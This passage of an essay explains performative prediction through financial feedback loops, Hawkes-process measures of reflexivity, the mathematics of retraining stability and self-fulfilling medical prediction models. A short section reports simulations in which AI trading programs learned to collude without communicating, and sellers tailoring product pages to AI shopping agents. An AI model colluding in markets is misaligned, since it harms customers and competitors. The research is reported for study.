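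This is a serious test, but it has the same weakness as the held-out test on the concert traffic, because it compares the model with a year in which banks may never have had to sell together. The danger it can miss is what Danielsson and Shin call endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. It arises when people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings. Danielsson and Shin compare markets to poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. They argue that value-at-risk models instead treat the market like roulette, where a gambler can learn the odds from past spins because nobody's bet affects the wheel.

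An example from engineering is London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed so badly on its opening day in June 2000 that it stayed closed for over 18 months. The sideways pushes of pedestrians walking at random should cancel out, but when the bridge moved slightly, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further. In later tests, the movement grew only a little as people were added, up to 156, and then rose sharply with ten more, so the bridge would have passed a trial with 100 walkers.

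An invented example shows how a shared risk limit can work in the same way. Ten banks each hold $100 million of the same asset. Each has a value-at-risk limit of $2 million, and their models estimate this risk at 2% of the position, so all are exactly at the limit. Every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%, and each 1% fall in price adds a quarter of a percentage point to measured risk. Bad news then lowers the price by 2%.

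| Step | Fall in price | Measured risk | Largest permitted position | Sales by all ten banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 2.0% | 2.50% | $80.0m | $180m |
| After first sales | 1.8% | 2.95% | $67.8m | $108m |
| After second sales | 1.1% | 3.22% | $62.1m | $49m |
| After third sales | 0.5% | 3.34% | $59.8m | $20m |

In the first row, the news leaves each position worth $98 million and measured risk rises to 2.5%. A limit of $2 million now permits a position of only $2 million ÷ 0.025 = $80 million, so each bank sells $18 million. Those sales push the price down by another 1.8%, which raises measured risk again and forces another round of sales. Macrosynergy's *Risk (management) shocks* gives the general rule that, with a fixed risk budget, a doubling of measured risk means selling half the position.

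The sales eventually stop with the price down about 5.6%, nearly three times the effect of the news. If only one bank had such a limit, the total fall would be about 2.2%. If sales moved the price twice as much, as they might when investors are nervous, the ten banks would drive it down by about 12%. Every bank obeys its limit throughout, and each model correctly shows that risk has risen, but the original figure of 2% did not account for the other nine banks.

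Zigrand, Danielsson and Shin (2001), in *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, simulated the feedback in a whole market. When traders widely adopted value-at-risk limits, prices were lower and more volatile, with deeper and longer troughs, than when nobody used them. The size of the effect depends on the simulated market, just as it depends on the invented numbers in the table. Real banks also hold different assets and have different limits, and Danielsson and Shin expect little feedback when active traders' positions are diverse. Using similar models can erode that diversity. In Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, traders also cut exposure when past correlations break down, so trouble in one market can force sales in others.

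Regulators set these limits because a bank without one can keep holding a losing position until it fails, and its failure hurts other banks too. Many regulators also understood the feedback. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices. They loosened it again in 2002 to prevent forced sales. Danielsson and Shin credit them for this but maintain that the rules as a whole still treated each institution in isolation.

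Suspending a rule in a crisis works only if officials act in time, and firms that expect a suspension may take more risk beforehand. The Basel Committee later changed the measure itself, adding from 2009 a value-at-risk figure calculated from a past period of severe stress. This figure is higher than ordinary value-at-risk in calm times and moves less when prices start to fall, so it should force fewer sales at the worst moment. But data from a past period of stress still reflect the positions and models that banks had then. The Lucas critique therefore applies, since relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

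### Crowded trades in August 2007

Firms can also act alike without any common rule when they find the same profitable strategy. Danielsson and Shin give the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998. Its success attracted imitators at other funds and investment banks. As they crowded into the same trades, profits shrank, and firms borrowed more to keep up their returns.

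In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer suddenly lost very large sums. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo could not see the funds' holdings, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, which bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The simulated portfolio lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained 5.92% on Friday. Funds trading with borrowed money would have lost a multiple of the 6.85%, and some had sold by Friday and missed the recovery.

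Khandani and Lo concluded that one or more large funds had probably been forced to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Those sales hurt every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold too. The rebound supports this explanation, because there would have been no reason for prices to recover within days if bad news about the companies had moved them. The simulated strategy's average return had also dropped from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, which is consistent with more and more money going into the same trades. Khandani and Lo inferred this account from prices and presented it as a hypothesis.

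Each fund could have tested its strategy honestly on years of data without properly validating it, because the data contained the strategy's past returns but not the amount of money other funds had since put into it.

### Measuring how much market activity feeds on itself

Soros offered no way to measure reflexivity. Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette proposed one in *Quantifying Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2012), using a model first developed by the statistician Alan Hawkes and later popular for earthquakes, where one shock triggers aftershocks. The rate of events at time t is

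λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ),

where μ is the rate of events that come from outside, such as reactions to news, and the sum runs over all earlier events tᵢ. Each earlier event raises the current rate by an amount φ that fades with time. Adding up φ over all later times gives n, the average number of further events that one event triggers directly.

If n is 0.7, one outside event triggers 0.7 others on average, which trigger 0.49 more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 events. The outside event is 30% of that total, and feedback produces the other 70%. As n approaches 1, the total grows without limit.

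Filimonov and Sornette counted price changes in a widely traded S&P 500 futures contract. They estimated that feedback accounted for about 30% of the changes in 1998 and more than 70% from 2007. Computers took over much of the trading during this period.

In *Critical Reflexivity in Financial Markets* (2013), Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud disputed the trend. They studied the same contract but let the influence of an event fade over days instead of minutes. Their estimate of n was close to 1 in every period from 1998 to 2011. On this view, markets had always been near the critical point, and faster trading had only compressed the same feedback into less time. Filimonov and Sornette answered in 2015 that the method can wrongly produce values near 1. If the outside rate μ varies during the day and the analyst treats it as constant, busy periods look like long chains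 of aftershocks.

The dispute is over whether the activity reflects a long memory of past events or a changing flow of news, which is hard to tell from the data. Even if researchers agreed on the value of n, it would not show how much of the feedback came from shared models. When two traders react to the same announcement a second apart, the first trade appears to trigger the second. The same thing happens when a fund splits a large order into pieces to hide its size.

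### AI agents that trade and shop alike

AI agents could make such common behaviour more frequent, because thousands of customers may use copies of one model. Experiments so far have given mixed results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve replaced the people in a classic trading experiment with language models. Each trader receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. The models relied more on their own hints than people do and followed the crowd less. When explicitly instructed to maximise profit, they followed it in situations where that was the best choice.

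Herding means copying others. Less of it is good news about bubbles, but two copies of a model that receive the same news can still make the same trade without observing each other. The ten banks in the example did not copy one another either.

Learning can also lead separate agents to the same behaviour. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, reports simulations of trading programs that learned by trial and error. The programs came to earn more than they would have under competition, without agreeing or communicating. In some conditions, they learned strategies that punished a rival for trading aggressively. In others, they shared a learning bias that made them avoid aggressive trading after a few bad results. In either case, inspecting one program's code would reveal no plan to collude.

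Shopping agents raise a similar problem outside finance. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had AI models shop in a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but they preferred different columns and differed in how strongly they reacted to price. For some products, a model concentrated its purchases on a few of the available options. Customers who use the same model may therefore all get the same product, and switching models could change which product a customer gets.

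The study also tested one way sellers might respond. Another AI agent made small changes to product descriptions to suit the shopping agents' preferences, and in some cases the product's market share rose substantially. These were all laboratory markets, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so the measured preferences probably no longer hold in detail, but sellers still have an incentive to tailor their descriptions to whatever the agents prefer. A developer who tests one shopping agent in a store with fixed listings will not see products sell out because thousands of agents choose the same one, or sellers rewrite their pages to attract those agents.

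## The mathematics of a model that changes its own data

Drivers, borrowers, school staff and traders respond to models for different reasons. The theory of performative prediction leaves out those reasons and describes only which data appear once a given model is in use. It shows when repeated retraining, the usual response to growing errors, leads to a model that fits the data its use produces, and how good that model is.

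### One model, one distribution

Training a model means choosing its parameters θ. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z, usually a set of features x and an outcome y. A common loss is the squared difference between the model's forecast and y. In ordinary machine learning, the goal is to find the θ with the lowest average loss on one fixed distribution of data.

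In the 2020 framework of Perdomo and colleagues, every θ has a distribution of its own. The distribution map D(θ) is the rule that gives the distribution of data that appears once the model with parameters θ is in use. If θ is the travel time shown to drivers leaving the concert, D(15) describes the evenings with 40-minute trips on the country road. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

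PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameters θ appear in both the loss and the data distribution. With a held-out test set, developers can vary θ in the loss, but the distribution stays as it was when the data were collected.

"The best model" can therefore mean one that is performatively stable or one that is performatively optimal. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that its deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, with each model judged on the data that its own deployment produces. Stability is much easier to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, developers can deploy one model, retrain it and see whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would need to know how well every other model would do on the data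 that its own deployment would produce.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Suppose there are two kinds of coin, marked X = +1 and X = −1. Without any forecast, the first kind lands heads with probability ½ + μ and the second with probability ½ − μ. The model forecasts a probability of ½ + θX, and the forecast shifts the true probability, which becomes

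½ + μX + εθX.

If ε is positive, the forecast is self-fulfilling, because a higher forecast makes heads more likely. If ε is negative, it is self-negating.

If the true probability is ½ + b and the forecast is ½ + θ, the expected squared error is ¼ − 2bθ + θ². Substituting b = μ + εθ gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The ordinary model is fitted to coins that nobody has forecast, so θ = μ. A stable model must match the bias it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, or θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal model minimises PR(θ), which gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2, the three models compare as follows.

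| Model | θ at ε = 0.1 | Error once deployed | θ at ε = −0.3 | Error once deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.200 | 0.2020 | 0.200 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.222 | 0.2006 | 0.154 | 0.2263 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.2000 | 0.125 | 0.2250 |

The ordinary model's expected squared error is 0.21 on the old data. When ε = −0.3, it rises to 0.234 after deployment, because the first kind of coin now lands heads 64% of the time but the model still forecasts 70%.

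At ε = 0.1 the error falls to 0.202, although the forecast has become wrong here too. The first coin now lands heads 72% of the time, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A drop in error after deployment therefore doesn't prove that the model still describes the world correctly.

The optimal model is not the best fit to its own data. At ε = 0.1, it forecasts a 75% chance of heads for a coin that lands heads 72.5% of the time. The exaggeration makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it also makes the coin more lopsided, which reduces performative risk by more than the inaccuracy increases it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the model to the data "learning" and moving the data towards the model "steering". Both can lower performative risk.

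### Measuring how far the data move

Proving anything about retraining requires a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. The theory measures the gap between two distributions by the earth mover's distance, W₁. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels. If every borrower raises a credit score by 3 points, the distance between the old and new distributions is 3. It is also 3 if one borrower in ten raises the score by 30 points and the others do nothing.

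A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the parameters. Sensitivity is thus an upper limit on how far the data move for each unit of change in the model. In the coin example it equals the size of ε, ignoring the sign.

In a safety argument, a low sensitivity under this definition does not rule out a drastic response by a few people, such as the pedestrian who steps out on one trip in 100,000, because the distance is an average. The limit must also hold for every pair of models, so a single pair can disprove it, but no finite number of deployments can confirm it without further assumptions.

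### Why retraining can settle down

Write G(θ) for the model that developers get by retraining on the data from D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues' theorem needs two conditions on the loss. It must be β-smooth, meaning that its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β for each unit of change in the parameters or the data point. It must also be γ-strongly convex, meaning that as the parameters vary, the loss curves upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least γ. Under these conditions,

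‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point.

If two models' parameters differ by 1, the data they produce differ by at most ε, so the average slope of the loss differs by at most εβ between the two sets of data. Retraining moves the parameters to the minimum of the average loss, where this slope is zero. With curvature γ, changing the slope by εβ moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ, so the two retrained models differ by at most that much. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and they all converge to the same point.

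In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is the absolute value of ε. When ε = −0.3, retraining from the ordinary model gives 0.140, then 0.158, 0.153 and 0.154, with each correction overshooting by less than the one before.

Convergence can still be slow. Ten rounds of retraining reduce the distance to the stable model to less than a thousandth of what it was if the ratio is 0.5, but the same reduction can take 66 rounds if the ratio is 0.9. At Wisconsin's pace of one retraining a year, that would be 66 years.

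### When retraining never ends

Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped. One counterexample uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and an outcome y = εθ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so it has no curvature. If θ starts slightly above zero, y is positive and the best response is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next model is θ = 1, and retraining keeps jumping between the two extremes however small ε is.

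The response can also be too strong for retraining to converge. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, each retraining raises θ by 1, so no stable model exists. At ε = 1.1, a stable model exists at θ = −10, but retraining moves away from it unless it starts exactly there.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an abstract example in which the data change abruptly, and it fits the country road. Let θ be the forecast probability, shown to every driver, that the road will jam. If θ is below ½, everyone takes the road and it jams. If θ is ½ or more, everyone avoids it and it stays clear. After a jam, a model retrained on the latest evening's data will forecast 1. The road then stays clear, so the next model will forecast 0. The forecasts alternate forever, and every one of them is wrong.

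The optimal forecast is ½, with a squared error of ¼. It isn't stable, because the road stays clear at that forecast and retraining would move the forecast to 0. No stable forecast exists here, though a published forecast can come true under other kinds of response.

### A stable model can be the worst one

When the response is weak, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

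‖θ_optimal − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in the data. For the coin at ε = 0.1, with θ restricted to the range from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.028.

The bound limits the distance between parameters, but when the response is stronger, it still allows a large difference in performance. For example, an invented fund chooses a position θ between −1 and 1, where a negative position is a bet on falling prices. Each unit gains z and holding the position costs ½θ², so the fund's loss is ½θ² − θz. The fund's own trades move the price in its favour, so z = 0.8θ. These values satisfy the theorem's conditions, with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8.

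The fund starts with a position of 1 and observes a gain of 0.8 per unit. If that gain were fixed, the best position would be 0.8, so the fund cuts to that. The gain then drops to 0.64, the fund cuts again, and its position shrinks towards zero, the only stable position. Retraining therefore converges, as the theorem guarantees. But the fund's profit at position θ is 0.8θ² − 0.5θ² = 0.3θ², so zero is also the least profitable position available.

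Perdomo and colleagues showed that performative risk can be concave rather than convex even when all the conditions for convergence hold. So when a model stops changing, developers learn that it fits the data it produces, but not whether another model would have produced better data.

### What the credit simulation covered

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit-scoring dataset with 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. The researchers let people adapt three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used and how many open credit lines and property loans they had. The other features, such as age, stayed fixed, and so did whether each person defaulted.

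The data described real people, but their responses were simulated. As in the model of the Nairobi experiment, each person weighed a lower predicted chance of default against the effort of changing their behaviour. Their best choice was to shift the adaptable features from x to x − εθ, where ε is the inverse of the difficulty of changing a behaviour. Unlike the people in Nairobi, everyone in the simulation found the change equally easy.

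Full retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large. The loss had γ of about 0.054 and β of at least 2, so the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Only one of the tested settings, ε = 0.01, met that condition. A slower method, which takes a single step towards a better model between deployments, also converged for small values of ε, although none of the settings met the stricter condition that its theorem requires.

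The guarantee is therefore conservative, and retraining can work well outside the range it covers. But a developer outside that range has to deploy models to real people to find out whether retraining works.

### Mixing models when no single one is stable

The usual condition is still that ε be small relative to the curvature of the loss, as *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) notes. Work from 2025 and 2026 has shown what is possible without this condition.

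Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model to a matching precision is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model's parameters. They also prove, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that any method that learns about the response only by retraining can need exponentially many rounds. These are worst-case results. In the example with y = 1 + 1.1θ, anyone who knows the formula can find the stable model by simple algebra, but retraining proceeds without that knowledge.

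The alternative is to choose at random among several models. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) return to the alternating example, but the developers now retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. On the country road, the forecasts then run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½, and the road jams on about half the evenings. No single forecast is stable, but a random draw from this sequence is nearly stable, because no fixed forecast would have had a noticeably lower error over those same evenings.

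An algorithm's regret is its total loss over T rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that, for any distribution map, a random mixture of the models such an algorithm deploys is stable up to an error of regret divided by T. No-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, so they also hold when a population responds to the model. In 2025 Perdomo had proved a narrower version for yes-or-no outcomes, in which forecasts change outcomes but not features.

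This requires many deployments. For some losses, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number to roughly d·log(1/δ) for a model with d parameters and an error of δ, and prove that very accurate solutions can't be reached with many fewer in the worst case. They also show that when εβ/γ is at most 1 and the parameters lie in a bounded range, averaging the parameters of such a mixture gives a single stable model. Their motivating example is a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. That many deployments might be enough for a model with ten parameters but not for one with a million. The proofs also require a loss that is convex in the parameters, which rules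 out most neural networks.

Stability is also now a weaker guarantee. On the country road, the mixture is stable even though traffic swings between a jam and an empty road. The guarantee compares the deployed models with alternatives only on data that the deployed models produced, and the alternatives might have produced quite different data.

Farina and Perdomo argue that the older assumption of a gradual response is plainly false wherever people act on a threshold, as when a school helps students whose scores fall below a cutoff. They cite a jump in Wisconsin's graduation rates, but the evidence for that jump is weak. Even with a cutoff, the overall data change gradually if students' scores are spread out, because a small change in the model moves only a few students across it. The argument is strongest when everyone sees the same forecast, as on the country road, or when many people have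 nearly the same score.

### Responses that take time

The basic framework assumes that the data follow D(θ) as soon as the model θ is deployed. Drivers may adjust within hours, but borrowers may take years to learn what a lender rewards. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) uses a transition map that takes the current distribution d and the deployed model θ and returns the next distribution.

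In one version, a fixed share of the population adapts in each period. If the share is 10%, the data show only a tenth of the eventual response after the first period and 90% of it after 22 periods. In another version, different groups hear about a new model at different times, so the slowest group is still responding to a model that the developers replaced several rounds ago.

Delayed effects can prevent retraining from converging, as well as slow it down. Brown and colleagues give an example with squared loss in which the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the current outcome and θ is the model's prediction. At ε = 0.6, raising θ by 1 raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first period. The basic theorem requires this response to be below 1, so a developer who measured it after one period would expect retraining to converge. But if θ stays at its new value, the increase carries over and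 adds 0.36 in the second period, 0.216 in the third, and so on, for a total of 1.5. Retraining therefore diverges whether the developer retrains every period or waits for the data to settle, and would converge only if ε were below ½.

Brown and colleagues prove that if the population responds weakly enough to the model, retraining every period converges to a model and a distribution that no longer changes under it. They compare this with keeping each model in place until the population has caught up. In the version with slow groups, both approaches take a similar amount of time, but waiting requires fewer rounds of retraining, so it is useful mainly when retraining is expensive.

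### Several models, one population

A population may also respond to several developers at once. Farina and Perdomo describe a condition, due to Adhyyan Narang and colleagues, for retraining to converge in that case. If each of n developers has the same ratio r = εβ/γ, the condition is r√n < 1. At r = 0.3, one developer alone easily meets the condition, but a group meets it only if it has at most eleven developers.

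*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies developers who all predict the same outcome, which moves against their forecasts. Each developer has some influence on the outcome, and L is the sum of these influences. A hedge fund's influence, for example, might be the amount of capital it trades with. In every round, the developers adjust their models by an amount that depends on a learning rate. If the learning rates are small enough for the given L, the models converge to a point that is both stable and optimal. But for any fixed learning rate, a large enough L produces chaos in the mathematical sense, meaning that some pairs of starting points, however close, lead to paths that repeatedly come together and separate again.

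Their simulation uses models with two features, where p is the weight on the first and 1 − p the weight on the second. If all the developers start from the same model, the next weight is

p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)·exp(α(p − 0.7))), with α = 20η(1 + L).

The stable weight is 0.7. With η = 0.05 and L = 14, a weight that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.998, then 0.84, 0.39, 0.98 and 0.47, and never settles. If each developer has an influence of 1, the same formula implies that a small deviation from 0.7 dies out with eight developers but grows with nine. If a ninth developer entered the market, the other eight's earlier tests would no longer apply, even if those eight had changed nothing.

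Chaos doesn't require competition, since one developer with enough influence can cause it alone. The proof covers a simple case, with two features and a shared learning rate, so it shows that chaos is possible, but not that it is common. The result matters in practice because a safe learning rate depends on the total influence of all the developers, which no single developer controls and few could measure.

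### The map that nobody has measured

All these results depend on the distribution map. In their February 2026 survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no real-world dataset that records a full one. Researchers have instead used invented distributions or, as in the credit simulation, added an invented response to real data. Such experiments can test whether an algorithm behaves as its theorem predicts, but they can't show how strongly any actual population responds.

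The survey gives several reasons for the gap. Each deployment reveals the data for only one model, so a dataset would contain only the few models that someone had tried and would probably miss the stable and optimal ones. The dataset would also be tied to one type of model, because the same parameters mean something different in another design. Deploying many models on people just to see how they react would also be expensive and sometimes unethical.

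Part of the difficulty comes from defining the map in terms of a model's parameters, because the people it affects respond to its decisions and few of them ever see the parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a 2023 reformulation by Mehrnaz Mofakhami and colleagues that measures sensitivity by how far a model's outputs change. Two models that always give the same outputs then count as the same model. The reformulation also requires the loss to be convex only in the outputs, a condition that neural networks can meet much more easily. This brings the theory closer to practice, but applying it still requires measuring how people respond to the model.

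Studies of real responses, such as those in Wisconsin and Nairobi, measure the map from deployed model to resulting data at only a few isolated points. To fill in the rest, researchers must assume the map's shape. If they know that the coin's response is a straight line, they can work out ε from two deployments with enough data. On the country road, forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would all be followed by a jam. The data would be identical each time, so researchers would estimate a sensitivity of zero, even though the road would be empty at a forecast of 0.5.

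## When a prediction can survive being acted on, and why accuracy is not enough

The 1954 reply to Morgenstern's doubts about public forecasts proves that a correct public forecast exists under fairly mild conditions. The simplest version of the proof can be worked out by hand. The proof does not show that anyone can find that forecast, or that people are better off when it comes true.

### The curve that has to cross the diagonal

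In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner or towards the underdog. Both arguments use a reaction curve R, where R(p) is the outcome after forecasters publish the forecast p. A public forecast is correct if R(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of R.

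Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the proof for a single number as a drawing. They scale the outcome to lie between 0 and 1 and plot it in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the outcome equals the forecast. The outcome that follows a forecast of 0 is a point on the left edge, which cannot be below the diagonal, and the outcome that follows a forecast of 1 is a point on the right edge, which cannot be above it. An unbroken curve joining these points must therefore meet the diagonal, and the forecast at that point comes true. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem proves the same result.

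In the concert traffic example, suppose that 900 − 20p drivers take the country road when the published travel time is p minutes. A forecast of 15 minutes then attracts 600 drivers, and the trip takes 40 minutes, as before. In general the trip takes 10 + (900 − 20p)/20 = 55 − p minutes, so a forecast of 27.5 minutes attracts 350 drivers and is correct even though it changes the traffic.

That number can be hard to find. If a forecaster always published the previous evening's travel time, the forecasts would alternate between 15 and 40 minutes forever. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that forecasters in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole reaction curve, including how far people believe the forecast. Suppose half the drivers ignore the display and, as on evenings without a forecast, only one in ten of that half takes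 the country road. The trip then takes 35 − p/2 minutes, and the correct forecast is about 23 minutes. A forecast of 27.5 minutes would be about six minutes too high.

Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting lay in private, or unpublished, predictions. The concert example suggests otherwise, because data from past evenings were enough for an accurate private forecast but contained no information about the slope of the reaction curve. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

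### What a jump in the curve does

The argument from the drawing fails if the reaction curve can jump. On the country road of the previous section, all the drivers change their minds at a forecast of ½, so the curve runs along the top of the square, jumps to the bottom at ½ and never touches the diagonal.

Any real reaction curve has small jumps, because the number of drivers or voters who react is always a whole number, but these jumps hardly matter. If a million voters all have different thresholds for changing their minds, each jump is a millionth of the vote, and some forecast comes true to within that margin. Large jumps appear when many people share the same threshold.

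Forecasters can work around the large jump by choosing between two forecasts at random. Suppose they toss a coin each evening to decide whether to publish a 49.9% or a 50% chance of a jam. The road jams whenever they publish 49.9% and stays clear whenever they publish 50%, so it jams on about half the evenings. Rounded to whole percentages, the forecasts match the record. But a driver who reads the decimal place knows for certain whether the road will jam, and if enough drivers notice this, the reaction curve will change.

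### Why an accurate forecaster always exists

Perdomo (2025) generalized this repair in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. An efficient algorithm can find a forecaster that meets a formal definition of accuracy however people react to its predictions, even if a small change in a prediction makes their reaction jump. The result covers reactions that change outcomes but not features, so it applies to a school that tutors students with low scores but not to families that buy books for show.

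"Accurate" means multicalibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases given a 70% chance, the event happens in 70%. Multicalibration requires the match to hold within many groups as well, such as women over sixty. Formally, x stands for a person's features, p for the forecast and y for the outcome, and the modeller picks a collection of tests c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1. The forecaster passes if

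|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in the collection.

If the only test is one that always equals 1, the forecasts need to match the outcomes only on average. Perdomo interprets this as the goal of the 1954 papers. Larger collections of tests set stricter requirements.

One algorithm that works, K29, chooses each forecast from its own past errors. For every candidate p, it adds up the errors (outcome minus forecast) from earlier cases, giving more weight to cases where a similar person received a forecast near p. A positive total means that forecasts near p have been too low for people like this one, and a negative total means that they have been too high. The algorithm picks a p where the total is zero, or an extreme forecast of 0 or 1 if no such p exists. The pencil argument applies again, but the curve that has to be continuous is now the algorithm's own error total, which its designers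 control, so people's reactions to forecasts may jump. After n rounds the modeller keeps all n versions of the forecaster and draws one at random for each new person.

The guarantee improves slowly with more forecasts. With 100 tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound gives an ε of about 0.21 after 10,000 forecasts and about 0.02 after a million. Even an ε of 0.02 does not protect small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population can contribute at most 0.01 to the average, so every forecast about its members could be completely wrong without violating the bound. A safety requirement about rare injuries would need far more data or a different kind of guarantee.

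### Calibrated and uninformative

Perdomo also showed that such a forecaster can be the worst one available. Suppose a published forecast p makes the event happen with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most ½, and with probability p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast matches the probability it produces. A random choice between ½ and a number just above it passes every test that varies continuously with the forecast, but its expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as for guessing a fair coin. A forecaster who always published 0 would have an error of only 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time.

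In this example, every forecast is within one percentage point of the probability that results from publishing it. The event happens 1% of the time if forecasters publish 0 and 99% of the time if they publish 1, so the two forecasts have the same error. Even if the event were a bank failure, someone judging only by accuracy would have no reason to prefer the first forecast to the second.

### Medical models that stay accurate while patients die

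A model can also stay accurate while the decisions based on it do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital treats all its end-stage cancer patients with radiotherapy to relieve their symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise giving it to fewer people. The hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

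A common measure of such a model is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. For example, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 70% survive six months with or without treatment. In the fast-growing group, 50% survive six months with treatment and 30% without it.

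| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, all treated | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After the model, only slow-growing treated | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model appears to have improved. Withholding treatment has widened the gap between the two groups, which makes survivors easier to identify.

A hospital could also make the opposite mistake and withdraw a model that helps patients. Suppose a model flags people at high risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them a drug that no one received before. If the drug works, the flagged patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might conclude that the model had failed, when the AUC fell because the treatment saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in their setting, a change in AUC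 has a clear meaning only to someone who also knows whether the predicted outcome is good or bad and whether doctors previously treated everyone or nobody.

A calibration check would detect the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecasts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% of patients now survive. It would not show whether the change helped patients, because a successful treatment also makes old forecasts wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. A model that is calibrated at both times was therefore not useful for deciding whom to treat.

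Retraining then hides the harm. A new model fitted to the latest patients forecasts 30% survival for those with fast-growing tumours. The hospital keeps withholding their treatment and 30% of them survive, so the forecasts are now calibrated and stable. The later records contain no sign that survival used to be 50%.

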